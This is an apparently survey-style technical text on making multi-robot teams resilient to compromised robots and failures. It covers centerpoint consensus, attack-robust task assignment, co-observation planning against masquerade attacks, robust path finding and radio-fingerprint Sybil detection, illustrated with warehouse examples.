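Suppose four honest robots are at the packing station, at (10, 0) in metres, and four are at the north dock, at (0, 10). A clear, straight path connects the two. The robots want to meet somewhere between their current positions. Robots 4 and 9 both claim to be at (10, 10), and F = 2. A robot at the packing station discards two of the four zeros among the x values. Every y value of 10 is above its own 0, and it discards two of the six. Its new position estimate is

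x = (6 × 10 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 7.5

y = (4 × 10 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 5.

The path consists of points whose coordinates add up to 10, but these coordinates add up to 12.5. The robots at the north dock get (5, 7.5), which is equally far from the path. If the lying robots keep repeating their claim, the honest robots eventually agree on (6.5, 6.5), about 2 metres off the path and possibly inside a shelf.

The honest robots span their convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around their positions. Here the hull is just the path. Trimming each coordinate guarantees only that the result lies inside a box around the hull, and here that box is the whole 10-by-10-metre square.

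Taking medians doesn't solve the problem. The ten x values and the ten y values each have a median of 10, so the coordinate-wise median is (10, 10), where the liars claim to be. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, is about (6.3, 6.3). *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-Robot Systems Using Centerpoint* (Li, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with seven honest robots and three Byzantine ones in which both medians fall outside the hull.

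They propose using a centerpoint, which extends the median to more dimensions. In the plane, a point is a centerpoint of n reports if every straight line through it has at least a third of the reports on each side, counting reports on the line itself. At least one centerpoint always exists. With ten reports, each side must have at least four. The point (6.5, 6.5) fails because a line through it parallel to the path has only the two false reports on its far side. Any point on the path is a centerpoint because every line through it has one of the two groups of four on each side.

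The proof that a centerpoint stays within the honest hull follows the same reasoning. If it were outside, one could draw a line through it with all the honest robots strictly on one side. The other side would contain only false reports, and there are too few of those to make up a third. In d dimensions, the rule works for up to

F = ⌈n / (d + 1)⌉ − 1

false reports out of n, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten delivery robots on a floor can tolerate three, while ten drones in three-dimensional space can tolerate only two. The n is the number of reports that a robot actually receives, including its own. A delivery robot that hears only five others has six reports and can tolerate just one false one. To withstand both suspects, it must hear at least six.

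A centerpoint is quick to compute in two dimensions and manageable in three, but soon becomes impractical in higher dimensions. *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoints* (2020) applies the centerpoint rule to robots that must agree on positions, including where to meet.

Li and colleagues tested the centerpoint rule in a simulation in which 20 robots had to find a target. Each robot estimated the target's position from imprecise measurements of its distance and direction, then combined its estimate with those of the others. Six robots, the most the bound allows for 20, stood still and kept reporting the target at (0, 0), when it was at (4, 4). Without the attack, the team reached the target whether it used averages, either kind of median or centerpoints, and its estimates were more accurate than those of robots working alone. Under attack, only the centerpoint rule brought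 the honest robots to the target. In a second simulation, of small robots in a 3-by-2-metre arena, teams using medians stopped somewhere in the middle.

These results are promising, but all 20 robots could always hear one another, and the liars repeated one fixed lie instead of adapting to the others. Unlike the robots in the spill example, these robots also kept measuring the target themselves. Each new measurement pulled their estimates back towards the truth, so they could find the right answer instead of just agreeing on one within the honest range. Designers should have robots keep measuring the thing they need to agree on wherever that is possible.

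### Flocking and gathering

Robots in a flock need to agree on a direction. *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams* (Saulnier et al., 2017) applied W-MSR to this problem. Each robot discarded the most extreme headings it received from its neighbours. Because the links between robots change as a flock moves, the robots also adjusted their positions to keep the network robust enough for W-MSR to work. In simulations, the cooperative robots still agreed on a heading within the range of their initial headings.

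Li and colleagues object that W-MSR methods for flocking and formations can't guarantee agreement on vectors, for the same reason that trimming x and y separately fails. The objection applies if the robots trim the two components of a velocity, but not if they trim a single angle. Trimming an angle only works if the starting headings aren't spread all the way around the compass, because the plain average of 350 and 10 degrees, for example, is 180, which points the robots backwards.

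Trimming headings also wouldn't have stopped the attack that Gandhi and colleagues simulated on a flock of 125 robots, because the compromised robots lied about their positions instead of their headings. According to Wardega and colleagues, earlier tests of such defences involved only one or two attackers in teams of at most 20, so there is little evidence that these defences work in a flock of 125.

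Gathering at exactly one point is harder than agreeing on an approximate position. Most of the theory assumes robots with no memory, radio or shared coordinates. Each robot looks at where the others are, computes a destination and moves towards it.

For larger teams that move in lockstep, Agmon and Peleg showed that gathering is possible if fewer than a third of the robots are Byzantine, which would allow three in a team of ten. For teams in which any subset of the robots may act in each step, they found a method that tolerates one crashed robot. Défago, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2016) showed in *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* that Agmon and Peleg's impossibility result for three robots, one of them Byzantine, holds even if the robots make random choices and take turns in a fixed order.

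Crashed robots are much easier to deal with than Byzantine ones, which can move again each time the others are about to meet. Défago and colleagues give a method that works even if all but one of the robots crash, provided the robots act one at a time and can see how many others are at each spot.

The delivery robots are much better equipped, with a shared floor plan, clocks and radios, so the operator can choose an assembly point in advance and store it in every robot. The honest robots then don't have to agree on anything when the alarm sounds, and a compromised robot can't change where they meet.

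## Assigning tasks so that the plan survives the loss of some robots

Ten robots can agree on who does what and still fail to finish the work, because some of them may stop working after the plan starts. In the warehouse, nobody knows in advance which ones will stop, so the planner can't leave them out, and the plan has to work no matter which two robots drop out.

### Why greedy assignment is fragile

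Suppose three of the delivery robots have to photograph 11 shelves overnight for a stock check. Each shelf is a target, and a robot covers it by driving close enough to take a picture.

- Robot 1 has one possible route, which covers targets 1 to 6.
- Robot 2 can cover either 7 to 9 or 1 to 5.
- Robot 3 has one possible route, which covers 10 and 11.

The value v of a plan is the number of different targets it covers. This value has diminishing returns, because the more robots are already working, the more likely it is that they cover a newcomer's targets. Robot 2's route past targets 1 to 5 adds five targets if robot 1 stays in the charging area and none if robot 1 is working. The technical name for this property is submodularity. If plan B includes every route in plan A, and x is a further route, then

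v(A with x) − v(A) ≥ v(B with x) − v(B).

Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so planners often build one greedily, adding whichever route covers the most new targets. Here the greedy planner picks robot 1's route (six targets), then the route through targets 7 to 9 for robot 2, then robot 3's route, and covers all 11. If returns are diminishing and every robot does its job, a greedy plan has at least half the value of the best one.

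If robot 1 breaks down, however, the plan covers only 5 targets. A second photograph of the same shelf adds nothing to the value, so the greedy planner avoids overlap and leaves each target dependent on a single robot. It also does not penalize a plan in which more than half of the targets depend on the same robot.

### Planning as if the most valuable robots were gone

Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues (2018), in *Resilient Active Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*, treat the problem as a game. The planner chooses a plan S, and then an attacker who has seen it removes the routes A of up to α robots, picking the ones whose loss hurts most. The planner wants the plan with the highest value after that loss:

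max over S of [ min over A of v(S without A) ].

Checking every plan against every loss takes too long for a large team, so their algorithm approximates the answer in two steps:

1. Rank all the routes by their value on their own and select the best α, with at most one per robot. Zhou and colleagues call these the "bait", because an attacker is likely to go for them.
2. Assign the remaining robots greedily, as if the bait robots didn't exist.

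With α = 1, robot 1 is the bait. If we ignore robot 1, the best route for robot 2 is now 1 to 5, and robot 3 covers 10 and 11 as before. The plan misses targets 7 to 9, so it covers only eight targets, but it still covers at least six if any one robot fails.

| Robot lost | Targets covered, greedy plan | Targets covered, resilient plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8 |
| Robot 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 8 |
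| Robot 3 | 9 | 6 |

The method works because the attacker has no very good option. If it removes a bait robot, the damage is limited because the others planned without that robot. If it removes a different robot, a bait robot survives that is worth at least as much on its own as the one removed. However, the surviving robot's targets may overlap with another robot's. When robot 3 fails, for example, robot 1 still photographs its six shelves, but robot 2 is already photographing five of them.

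### What the guarantee is worth

The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the robots' work can overlap, which Zhou and colleagues measure by the curvature ν:

ν = 1 − smallest value of [v(S) − v(S without x)] / v(x),

taken over every possible plan S and every route x in it. The fraction compares what a route adds to the rest of the plan with what it is worth alone. A curvature of 0 means that routes never overlap, and a curvature of 1 means that some route can add nothing at all.

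After the worst loss, the algorithm's plan keeps at least this share of the best value that any plan could keep, where n is the number of robots:

½ × max[1 − ν, 1/(1 + α), 1/(n − α)].

For ten robots and two losses, the guarantee is a quarter of the optimum if the curvature is 0.5 and a sixth if it is 1. The stock check has a curvature of 1, because all of robot 2's targets can lie on robot 1's route. With three robots and one loss, its guarantee is a quarter of the optimum, or 1.5 targets. The algorithm did better than this and found the best plan, since the only alternative is the greedy plan, which has a worst case of 5 targets. A designer should therefore treat the guarantee as a minimum and simulate the actual tasks to see what to expect.

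A high guarantee doesn't make the plan robust either. An earlier algorithm of this kind, in *Resilient Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2017), finds an optimal solution when the curvature is zero. But with zero curvature no robot can cover for another, so even the best plan loses everything the missing robots were supposed to do.

### Target-tracking experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of six camera drones, each of which could fly in one of four directions. The drones tracked 30 to 60 targets on the ground, and the attacker blocked three or four cameras. The resilient plans came close to the best plans from an exhaustive search, and on average they beat greedy plans under the worst attack.

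With 30 targets, the resilient plans tracked 14 under the worst attack, 17 when the attacker chose robots by a quick greedy method, and 18 when the attacker chose at random. Against random attacks, ordinary greedy planning did about as well. In the stock check, for example, if each of the three robots is equally likely to fail, the greedy plan covers 7.3 targets on average and the resilient plan covers 7.

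It is sensible for the warehouse to assume the worst case for compromised robots, even though the intruder reprogrammed them before anyone made tonight's plan and so couldn't have picked the ones with the most valuable routes. A compromised robot can work normally until it gets a valuable route and then stop. It may also be able to win that route with a false bid. For flat batteries, the same assumption is pessimistic.

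*Resilient Active Information Gathering with Mobile Robots* (Schlotfeldt, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2018) supports a related method with both simulations and real-world experiments. *Robust Multi-Robot Active Target Tracking Against Sensing and Communication Attacks* (2021) considers attackers who cut radio links as well as block cameras, and reports that its planner keeps its advantage when the attack is not the worst possible. *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments* (2020) studies random and adversarial failures within one framework. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) is a more recent study of tracking with failing robots.

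### Planning in separate groups

The 2018 algorithm requires all the robots to be able to communicate at all times. *Distributed Attack-Robust Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Planning* (Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement. The robots exchange lists of neighbours and split into groups in which every robot can communicate with every other. Each group then runs the two-step algorithm on its own. Running K equal groups in parallel cuts the time spent evaluating plans by a factor of K².

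In a simulation with ten drones, 50 moving targets and four blocked cameras per round, the distributed version tracked 18.8 targets on average and the centralised one 17.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so splitting the team appears to have done no harm. Greedy planning did significantly worse than the distributed version. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the distributed version ran about 60 times faster than the centralised one. They based this estimate on running everything on one laptop and dividing the distributed version's time by the number of groups.

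The drawback is that each group prepares for all of the losses, because how many will fall on it can't be predicted. Suppose the warehouse shelves split the ten robots into groups of four, three and three. With α = 2, each group sets aside two bait robots, six in total. Bait robots pick their best routes ignoring overlap, so the team covers some shelves twice and misses others.

An improved version reduces this waste. Each robot compares the value of its best route with the values for all robots up to three radio hops away, and it stops counting as bait if its value isn't among the top α. In simulations with 20 and 100 robots, robots using this version tracked significantly more targets after the attack.

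Guarantees can also be a poor way to choose between algorithms. Zhou and colleagues show that if every robot takes its own best route and ignores the others, the plan keeps at least 1 − ν of the optimum. This is twice the share they prove for their distributed algorithm, yet the simple method performs worse in practice.

Both distributed versions assume that an attacked robot loses only its sensor and can still relay messages. A delivery robot that shuts down completely would also break any radio path that ran through it.

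### How many losses to plan for

α is the number of robots that may stop for any reason, so it is not the same as f. If the operator suspects two compromised robots and usually has one breakdown a night, α should be 3.

Planning for losses has a price even if none occur. In the stock check, the resilient plan gives up 3 of 11 targets on a quiet night to raise the worst case from 5 to 6. If an attack happens with probability q and always removes the most damaging robot, the expected numbers of targets are

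greedy: 11 − 6q

resilient: 8 − 2q.

The resilient plan does better on average only if q is above 3/4. When q is lower, the operator would still prefer it if covering fewer than six shelves had serious consequences, but not if the only goal were to get more photographs.

Zhou and colleagues present this trade-off more favourably. They found that resilient plans lost the smallest share of their targets under attack, and concluded that these plans would also do better on average if attacks happened half the time. This doesn't follow, since a plan can lose a smaller share simply because it covered fewer targets to begin with. In the stock check, the greedy plan loses 55% of its targets under attack and the resilient plan loses 25%, but with attacks half the time the greedy plan still averages 8 targets and the resilient plan 7.

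Preparing for more losses doesn't always help, either. With α = 2, the algorithm gives the same plan for the stock check as with α = 1. The worst pair of losses leaves only robot 3 and its two targets, as it would under the greedy plan. An operator who needs more than that would have to add a fourth robot.

For a team of ten, a computer can test each candidate plan against all 176 ways to lose up to three robots, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the formula. The operator can then compare the plans for α = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and decide how many targets to give up for a better worst case. Choosing α is harder when nobody can put a limit on the number of losses. Zhou and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for that situation, but acknowledge that it may not protect against any specific number of attacks.

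### Random delays are a different problem

Robots often fail at a task without breaking down, for example because traffic makes them miss a deadline. *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Temporal Constraints* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner for this problem. It uses known probabilities that each robot will finish each task within a given time. For each robot, it builds a tree of possible futures, with branches for trying or skipping a task and for success or failure, and finds the choices with the fewest expected missed tasks. If two robots' plans then include the same task, the planner tries forbidding it to one and then to the other, much as conflict-based search does with two conflicting routes.

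In simulations of three robot arms picking objects off a conveyor belt, this planner missed fewer objects than any of the four other methods tested. It also had the fewest late drone deliveries in San Francisco, except in one setting where another method did slightly better.

The paper doesn't show robustness to adversarial perturbation of costs, although the survey by Li and colleagues describes it that way. Its failures are random, and the planner is given their probabilities in advance. The only cost is a penalty that is the same for every missed task, and no attacker tampers with it. If a compromised robot could report its own success rate, it might claim to be nearly perfect and attract more work. The paper also assumes that the planner receives correct information about whether each task succeeded, which a lying robot would falsify.

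### Robots that report work they haven't done

Redundancy works well against a robot that stops communicating. If robot 1 sends no photographs, the planner can identify the missing targets, and under the resilient plan robot 2 has already covered five of them.

The algorithm even gives some protection against exaggerated claims. Suppose robot 3 is compromised and claims it can cover all 11 targets. With α = 1, the algorithm makes robot 3 the bait and plans for the others as if it were gone. Robot 1 covers targets 1 to 6, robot 2 covers 7 to 9, and the team misses only 10 and 11, which robot 3 should have covered.

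When robot 3 falsely reports that it has finished, the planner marks targets 10 and 11 as done and sends no other robot. If a backup robot is already on its way to one of them, an efficient planner will probably call it off, so the redundancy is of no use. With deliveries, robot 3 can claim the next job straight away and falsely report that one as finished too. Such false reports are worse than the task stealing that stopped simulated navigation teams from finishing, because there the planner still had the work marked as undone.

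The remedy is to keep a task open until a source other than the assigned robot confirms the result, and to give the task to another robot if no confirmation arrives by a deadline. The planner then handles a lying robot in the same way as a silent one, and redundancy works again. Completion times like those that Choudhury and colleagues use could help set the deadline. If honest robots finish 95% of deliveries within 90 seconds, reopening tasks after 90 seconds sends a second robot unnecessarily for one in 20 of their deliveries. The first robot may have already taken the parcel, so the operator may also need a spare item.

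The scanner at the packing station can confirm that a delivery has arrived with almost no extra work. Photographs of shelves are harder to verify because only another robot can check them. As with reports of a blocked aisle, the planner needs three matching reports to withstand two colluding liars, so it would have to send five robots to each shelf to be sure of including three honest ones. Five visits per shelf are too many for routine work.

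Checking tasks at random takes less work. Suppose the planner sends another robot, picked at random, to check one in five completed tasks. If a compromised robot has one accomplice among the other nine, each false report has an 18% chance of being exposed, and the robot has only a 14% chance of making ten without being exposed. When the checker contradicts a report, the planner can reopen the task without knowing which of the two robots is lying.

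In a related example of such checks from Wardega and colleagues, two of seven robots falsely report where they have seen a target. Two honest robots make wasted trips to the false locations before the lies come to light, while a third can see the real target and knows that both reports are wrong. Checks also have to come soon after the report, because the target may have moved, or a shelf may have been restocked, by the time the second robot arrives.

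## Checking that robots follow their assigned paths

When one robot checks another's finished task, it can't tell which route the other robot took. Suppose a technician is repairing a shelf, and the central planner has closed the cells around her to all ten robots. Robot 4 could drive through the closed area and still deliver every parcel on time.

The planner normally tracks a robot by comparing its planned position with the position it reports. This catches accidental faults such as a slipping wheel, but a compromised robot can report its planned position while it drives somewhere else. As long as it doesn't hit or block an honest robot, the planner receives the same reports as if the compromised robot had kept to its route.

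Wardega, Tron and Li (2019), in *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks*, tested how often ordinary plans let a compromised robot detour to a secure cell without any other robot noticing. They gave one robot full knowledge of everyone's routes and searched for such a detour. On open 8-by-8 grids with three to eleven robots, 89% to 98% of plans allowed one. On larger grids with obstacles, 94% to 100% did.

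### Routes that make robots see one another

Wardega, Tron and Li's defence uses the robots' cameras. Each robot reports which others it sees, and the planner compares these co-observations with the ones the plan should produce. A robot that leaves its route may miss a scheduled sighting or cause an unscheduled one.

Ordinary routes don't produce enough sightings, so the planner looks for routes that do. It needs a plan x such that, for every possible detour y,

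x is a valid plan, and y is not a successful attack on x.

In a successful attack, a compromised robot reaches a secure cell, avoids collisions and leaves every honest robot's sightings unchanged. Finding a secure plan is hard because the solver has to rule out every possible detour for each plan it considers. Wardega, Tron and Li gave the solver two hours per problem and let the secure plan run five steps longer than the ordinary one. The table shows the results for 50 problems of each size.

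| Grid | Robots | Obstacles | Ordinary plan already safe | Secure plan found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 43 |

With five robots on the largest grid, the solver ran out of time on 43 of 50 problems, so the method is not practical for a team of ten on a real warehouse floor. The secure plans can also defeat the purpose of having several robots. When robots had goals in different rooms, they had to travel together for much of the way.

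The guarantee also covers only one deviating robot. If robots 4 and 9 are both compromised, a scheduled meeting between them can't confirm that either followed its path, because each can falsely report seeing the other. Wardega, Tron and Li left collusion to future work.

### How far a robot can stray between sightings

Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning, Reachability Analysis*, extended scheduled sightings from grids to open floors. Suppose other robots see a robot at point q₁ at time t₁ and at point q₂ at time t₂. If its top speed is v, it can have visited a point q in between only if

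d(q₁, q) + d(q, q₂) ≤ v(t₂ − t₁),

where d is distance. These points fill an ellipse around q₁ and q₂. The plan is secure if none of the ellipses between consecutive sightings touches a closed area.

Suppose a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second is seen at two points 12 metres apart. If the sightings are 7 seconds apart, the robot can stray at most 3.6 metres sideways from the midpoint. If they are 10 seconds apart, it can stray up to 8 metres. The ellipse ignores shelves, so it includes places the robot couldn't reach. Overestimating the robot's reach is safer than underestimating it.

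Yang and Tron acknowledge that a secure plan may not exist and that security always reduces performance somewhat, so they add spare robots. Each route gets a small sub-team, and a spare can leave its sub-team to travel with another and provide the sightings, while the remaining robots keep their best routes. The method also finds the smallest number of spares needed. *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks* (2025) combines scheduled sightings with tasks that arrive while the robots are already moving. In the warehouse, a spare that spent last night in the same charging area as a compromised robot may be compromised too.

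### Telling robots less about the plan

*HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary routes but uses horizon-limiting announcements (HoLA) to change what the robots know about them. At each step, every robot reports whether its own move succeeded, which other robots it saw and where. The planner raises an alarm if an expected sighting is missing or an unexpected one appears. Fixed cameras can also report sightings.

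A robot can be sure of an unnoticed detour only if it knows where the others will be until it gets back. So the planner announces only the next few steps of everyone's routes. The announcement is short enough if it meets this condition:

for every detour into a closed area, at least one legal continuation of the announced steps would expose it.

The planner may have chosen a different continuation, so a robot that deviates might not be caught, but the planner ensures that the robot can't rule out being caught. Wardega and colleagues call a robot "stealthy" if it deviates only when it is certain to reach the closed area unnoticed. Such a robot stays on its route as long as the condition holds.

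The planner first computes routes with a standard method, then tests how much of them it can announce. If an announcement fails the test, the planner tries shorter ones and keeps the longest that passes, because robots cope better with a slow network when they know more of their route.

### The check on a small grid

Listing every possible future would take far too long, so Wardega and colleagues use a shortcut:

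1. Treat one robot as the suspect and all the others as honest.
2. Move the robots along the announced steps. After that, let each one spread to every cell it could legally reach. Stop when a cell where the suspect might be is next to a cell where another robot might be. This is the earliest possible sighting.
3. Search for a detour that enters the closed area, stays out of view of every cell where another robot might be, and still gets the suspect to the place of that sighting on time.
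4. If at least one possible sighting has no such detour, the announcement passes. Repeat this for every robot and every announcement.

In this example, the floor has five columns and five rows, and each robot sees only the four cells next to it. Robot 4 is loading at column 2, row 3. The cell to its left, in column 1, is closed. Robot 1 starts at the top of column 4, in row 5, and drives down one cell per step.

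Suppose the planner announces two steps. Robot 4 learns that it should stay where it is for both, and that robot 1 will be in row 4 and then row 3 of column 4, too far away to see it. Robot 4 could first be seen at step 3, when it might be told to move to column 3, next to robot 1. It can enter the closed cell at step 1, return at step 2 and still be in column 3 at step 3, so announcing two steps lets it leave its assigned path undetected.

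Now suppose the planner announces only one step. Robot 4 knows that robot 1 will be in row 4 at step 1, but not what happens next. At step 2, robot 4 might be ordered to be in column 3 with robot 1 beside it, and it couldn't get there in time from the closed cell, which is two moves away. The announcement therefore passes, even though the real plan keeps robot 4 where it is and nobody would have noticed the detour.

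The shortcut lets honest robots pass through one another, so it covers some futures that could never happen. Overstating where a suspect can go is safe, and Wardega and colleagues argue that overstating where witnesses can go doesn't make the planner rely on an impossible sighting. If robot 2 can't reach a cell only because robot 3 is in the way, then robot 3 could be the one in that cell, and it doesn't matter which of them sees the suspect. The procedure also keeps the suspect's possible cells separate from everyone else's, so the suspect and the witness can both reach their places in the same plan. The shortcut can still reject a safe announcement, in which case the robots learn less than they could have.

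A greater concern is that the check counts every legal movement as a possible future, even a loaded robot turning back for no reason. An attacker who knows that loaded robots head for the packing station can rule out many of these futures, and may therefore be certain of success in cases the check classes as uncertain.

### What the benchmark found

Wardega and colleagues tested HoLA on 100 standard path-finding problems with 10 to 100 robots. The floors were 32-by-32 grids with about 200 randomly placed obstacles. The researchers describe this as a warehouse benchmark, though the grids had no rows of shelves. The average plan lasted 49 steps.

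When the planner announced one step at a time, about 98% of scenarios passed the check. With longer announcements this fell to about 90%, and with only ten robots it fell to about 70%. With more than 70 robots it never dropped below 95%, because robots on a crowded floor see one another more often. The announcement always passed in scenarios where other robots saw the suspect at least every ten steps. Ten delivery robots on a large floor are therefore a hard case. Announcing fewer steps can't always make a route safe, since about 2% of scenarios failed even with one-step announcements. A suspect next to a closed area can drive in if no other robot is nearby. In that case, the operator would do better to put a fixed camera over the technician.

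According to the paper's introduction, the check takes at most two minutes for 100 robots on one processor core. But the results section reports an average of 2.11 minutes for 100 robots and 48 seconds for ten, with a maximum of six minutes across all scenarios. Each suspect is checked separately, so the planner can spread the work over several cores. Checking ten robots on eight cores should take about ten seconds.

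### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee assumes that robots deviate only when they are certain to go unnoticed. Wardega and colleagues also simulated "bold" robots, which head for the closed area and match the expected sightings as well as they can. With one-step announcements and co-observation, the planner missed 16% of their intrusions, compared with 80% when it relied on the robots' own position reports. When it announced more than 25 steps, it missed 64% with co-observation and almost 94% without. With a standard announcement scheme for handling delays, which revealed about 13 steps on average, it missed 37%. In the shorter conference version of *HoLA Robots*, co-observation exposed bold robots in 80% of scenarios.

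Against a bold robot, HoLA can detect a deviation but not prevent it. Detection is useful if the robot's goal is to photograph something over several nights, but it does much less to protect the technician, because the alert may come only after the robot has reached her.

The proof also assumes that compromised robots can't coordinate and don't know which other robots are compromised. Wardega and colleagues justify this by saying that the planner monitors the robots' messages and would detect any other radio traffic. In the warehouse, though, the same intruder may have reprogrammed both suspects and could have told each about the other in advance, without using the radio. Robot 4 would then know that robot 9 wouldn't report it. The operator could repeat the check for each suspect, ignoring a different possible accomplice each time, but this would take 90 checks instead of ten. It also wouldn't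 cover cases where both robots leave their routes, such as when robot 9 stands where the others expect to see robot 4. Painting large numbers on the robots would help the others tell them apart.

Compromised robots may also lie about others. If robot 4 doesn't know its accomplices, it must still assume that any witness is honest, so the guarantee for stealthy robots still holds. But robot 9 can fail to report a bold robot that drives past, or claim that it saw honest robot 2 in the closed area. The planner then has two contradictory reports, but the reports don't show which robot is lying. If it stops both, each false accusation also takes an honest robot out of service, so the operator needs a better rule for deciding which robot to believe.

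### Slow networks and late robots

Short announcements make the robots depend on steady radio contact. Suppose each step takes one second and robot 3 loses contact behind a shelf for five seconds. It keeps driving if it has its next 13 steps, but if it has only one, it stands still for about four seconds, and robots behind it may have to stop too. Wardega and colleagues acknowledge that one-step announcements make the team slower, but didn't measure by how much.

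A late robot can also cause a false alarm by missing a scheduled sighting. The planner could allow some extra time, but a compromised robot could use that time to stray further from its path. In the earlier example with sightings 7 seconds apart, accepting a robot up to 3 seconds late would let it stray 8 metres instead of 3.6.

Lateness can cause collisions as well. Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, deal with this by leaving gaps between robots. A plan is k-robust if it stays free of collisions when each robot is delayed by up to k steps. If π_i(t) is robot i's planned position at step t, this means that for every pair of robots i and j,

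π_i(t) ≠ π_j(t + Δ) for every Δ from 0 to k.

If robot 1 crosses junction H at step 1 and robot 2 crosses it at step 3, the plan tolerates a one-step delay for robot 1 but not a two-step delay. A 2-robust plan would have robot 2 cross at step 4 or later.

On an open 8-by-8 grid with ten robots, the total travel time rose from 49 steps to 51 for k = 1 and 53 for k = 2. Atzmon and colleagues conclude that robustness increases travel time only minimally, but their results for six robots on grids with obstacles are less favourable.

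| Obstacles among 64 cells | Total steps, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33.1 | 35.2 (+6%) | 36.3 (+10%) |
| 19 | 36.4 | 39.7 (+9%) | 42.5 (+17%) |
| 25 | 24.4 | 28.3 (+16%) | 29.5 (+21%) |
| 32 | 14.5 | 16.3 (+13%) | 18.7 (+30%) |

A warehouse with shelves on half its floor is closer to the last row, so the operator should expect 2-robust routes to add well over 10% to travel time. In return, the team has to change its plan less often. With 12 robots, setting k = 2 cut the average number of changes per run from almost 3.5 to less than 0.5. Computing the plans is manageable for ten robots, since Atzmon and colleagues' planners solved all 50 test problems on 32-by-32 grids with k = 2 within five minutes each. With 25 robots, they solved at most nine of 50. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticises such plans as too conservative and needing a lot of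 computation.

A 2-robust plan would also partly offset the drawbacks of short announcements, because a robot that waits up to two steps for its next instruction can't cause a collision. *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023) extends the idea to robots that keep receiving new deliveries. Its guarantee covers up to k consecutive delays per robot, after which the planner has to compute new routes.

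For longer delays, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing* (Atzmon, Stern and colleagues, 2020) examines rules that robots follow while carrying out a plan. Under one rule, robots must enter each place in the order the plan sets, so a robot that arrives early waits for its turn. This prevents collisions no matter how late a robot is, but *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) warns that the resulting routes can become much worse. A compromised robot can exploit the rule without entering a closed area or sending a false report. For example, if robot 4 is due at junction H before six other robots and stops just short of it, all six must wait.

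The planner then has to change the order or the routes. According to *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025), repairing a schedule with the fewest extra delays is APX-hard even when only one robot is late, so no fast method is likely to get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case.

It is better to limit the damage before the robots set off. *Measuring the Vulnerability of a Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solution* (Yoeli, Stern and Atzmon, 2021) uses a graph search to compute the most damage that one hijacked robot could do to a given plan, and then chooses a plan that is robust to such damage. The warehouse planner could run this search for each of the ten robots before it commits to a plan. The search considers only one hijacked robot at a time, so the operator would still have to test robots 4 and 9 together.

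## Deciding which robots to ignore

When robot 9 claims to have seen robot 2 in the closed area and robot 2 denies it, the planner has to decide whose reports to keep using. To do this, it must know which robot sent each report. In a Sybil attack, one robot poses as several, so the planner can no longer tell. If the two compromised robots each posed as five extra robots, the team of 10 would appear to have 20 members, 12 of them Byzantine.

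### Making each robot count once

The simplest protection is still a fixed fleet list with a secret key for each robot, which lets the others reject a message from "robot 11", which isn't on the list. This works less well when robots join and leave, because someone trusted has to keep issuing and cancelling keys. It also fails if the intruder copied robot 7's key in the charging area, since robot 4 could then send messages as robot 7.

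Gil, Kumar and colleagues found a way to detect false identities without keys in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (2017). Radio signals bounce off walls and shelves, so a receiver picks up one transmission from several directions. If robot 4 sends one message as "robot 11" and another as "robot 12", both arrive along the same paths. Robot 4 can't control the reflections, so changing the name in a message doesn't hide that both came from the same sender.

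In their system, a drone with two antennas 20 centimetres apart spins once on the spot and measures how much power arrives from each direction. The result is a fingerprint for each sender, with a peak for each path. The drone then computes its confidence in sender i:

confidence_i = β_i × Π (1 − γ_ij)

Here β_i is close to 1 if a peak points to where sender i claims to be, and γ_ij is close to 1 if sender i's fingerprint matches sender j's. The product runs over all the other senders. Either a false position or a shared fingerprint therefore brings the confidence close to 0. Changing the transmission power for each false name doesn't help the attacker, because the drone uses the ratio of the signals at its two antennas and the change cancels out.

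Gil and colleagues tested this indoors with up to ten honest ground robots. They treated a confidence below 0.5 as a sign of a fake, and compared the results with a simpler method that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | Fakes detected, fingerprint | Honest robots flagged, fingerprint | Fakes detected, signal strength | Honest robots flagged, signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
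| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

All these percentages are consistent with counts out of 27 fake and 33 honest robots, so 96.3% probably means that one of the 27 fakes went undetected. With counts this small, the exact rates are uncertain, but the advantage over signal strength is clear when the attacker varies its power.

The method also limited disruption to the robots' task. In one experiment, a delivery drone had to visit each client, returning to its depot after each visit. The ideal route averaged 10.9 metres. The drone flew 12.1 metres with the fingerprint check and 20.9 metres with the signal-strength check. Visiting every claimed client would have taken 41.8 metres.

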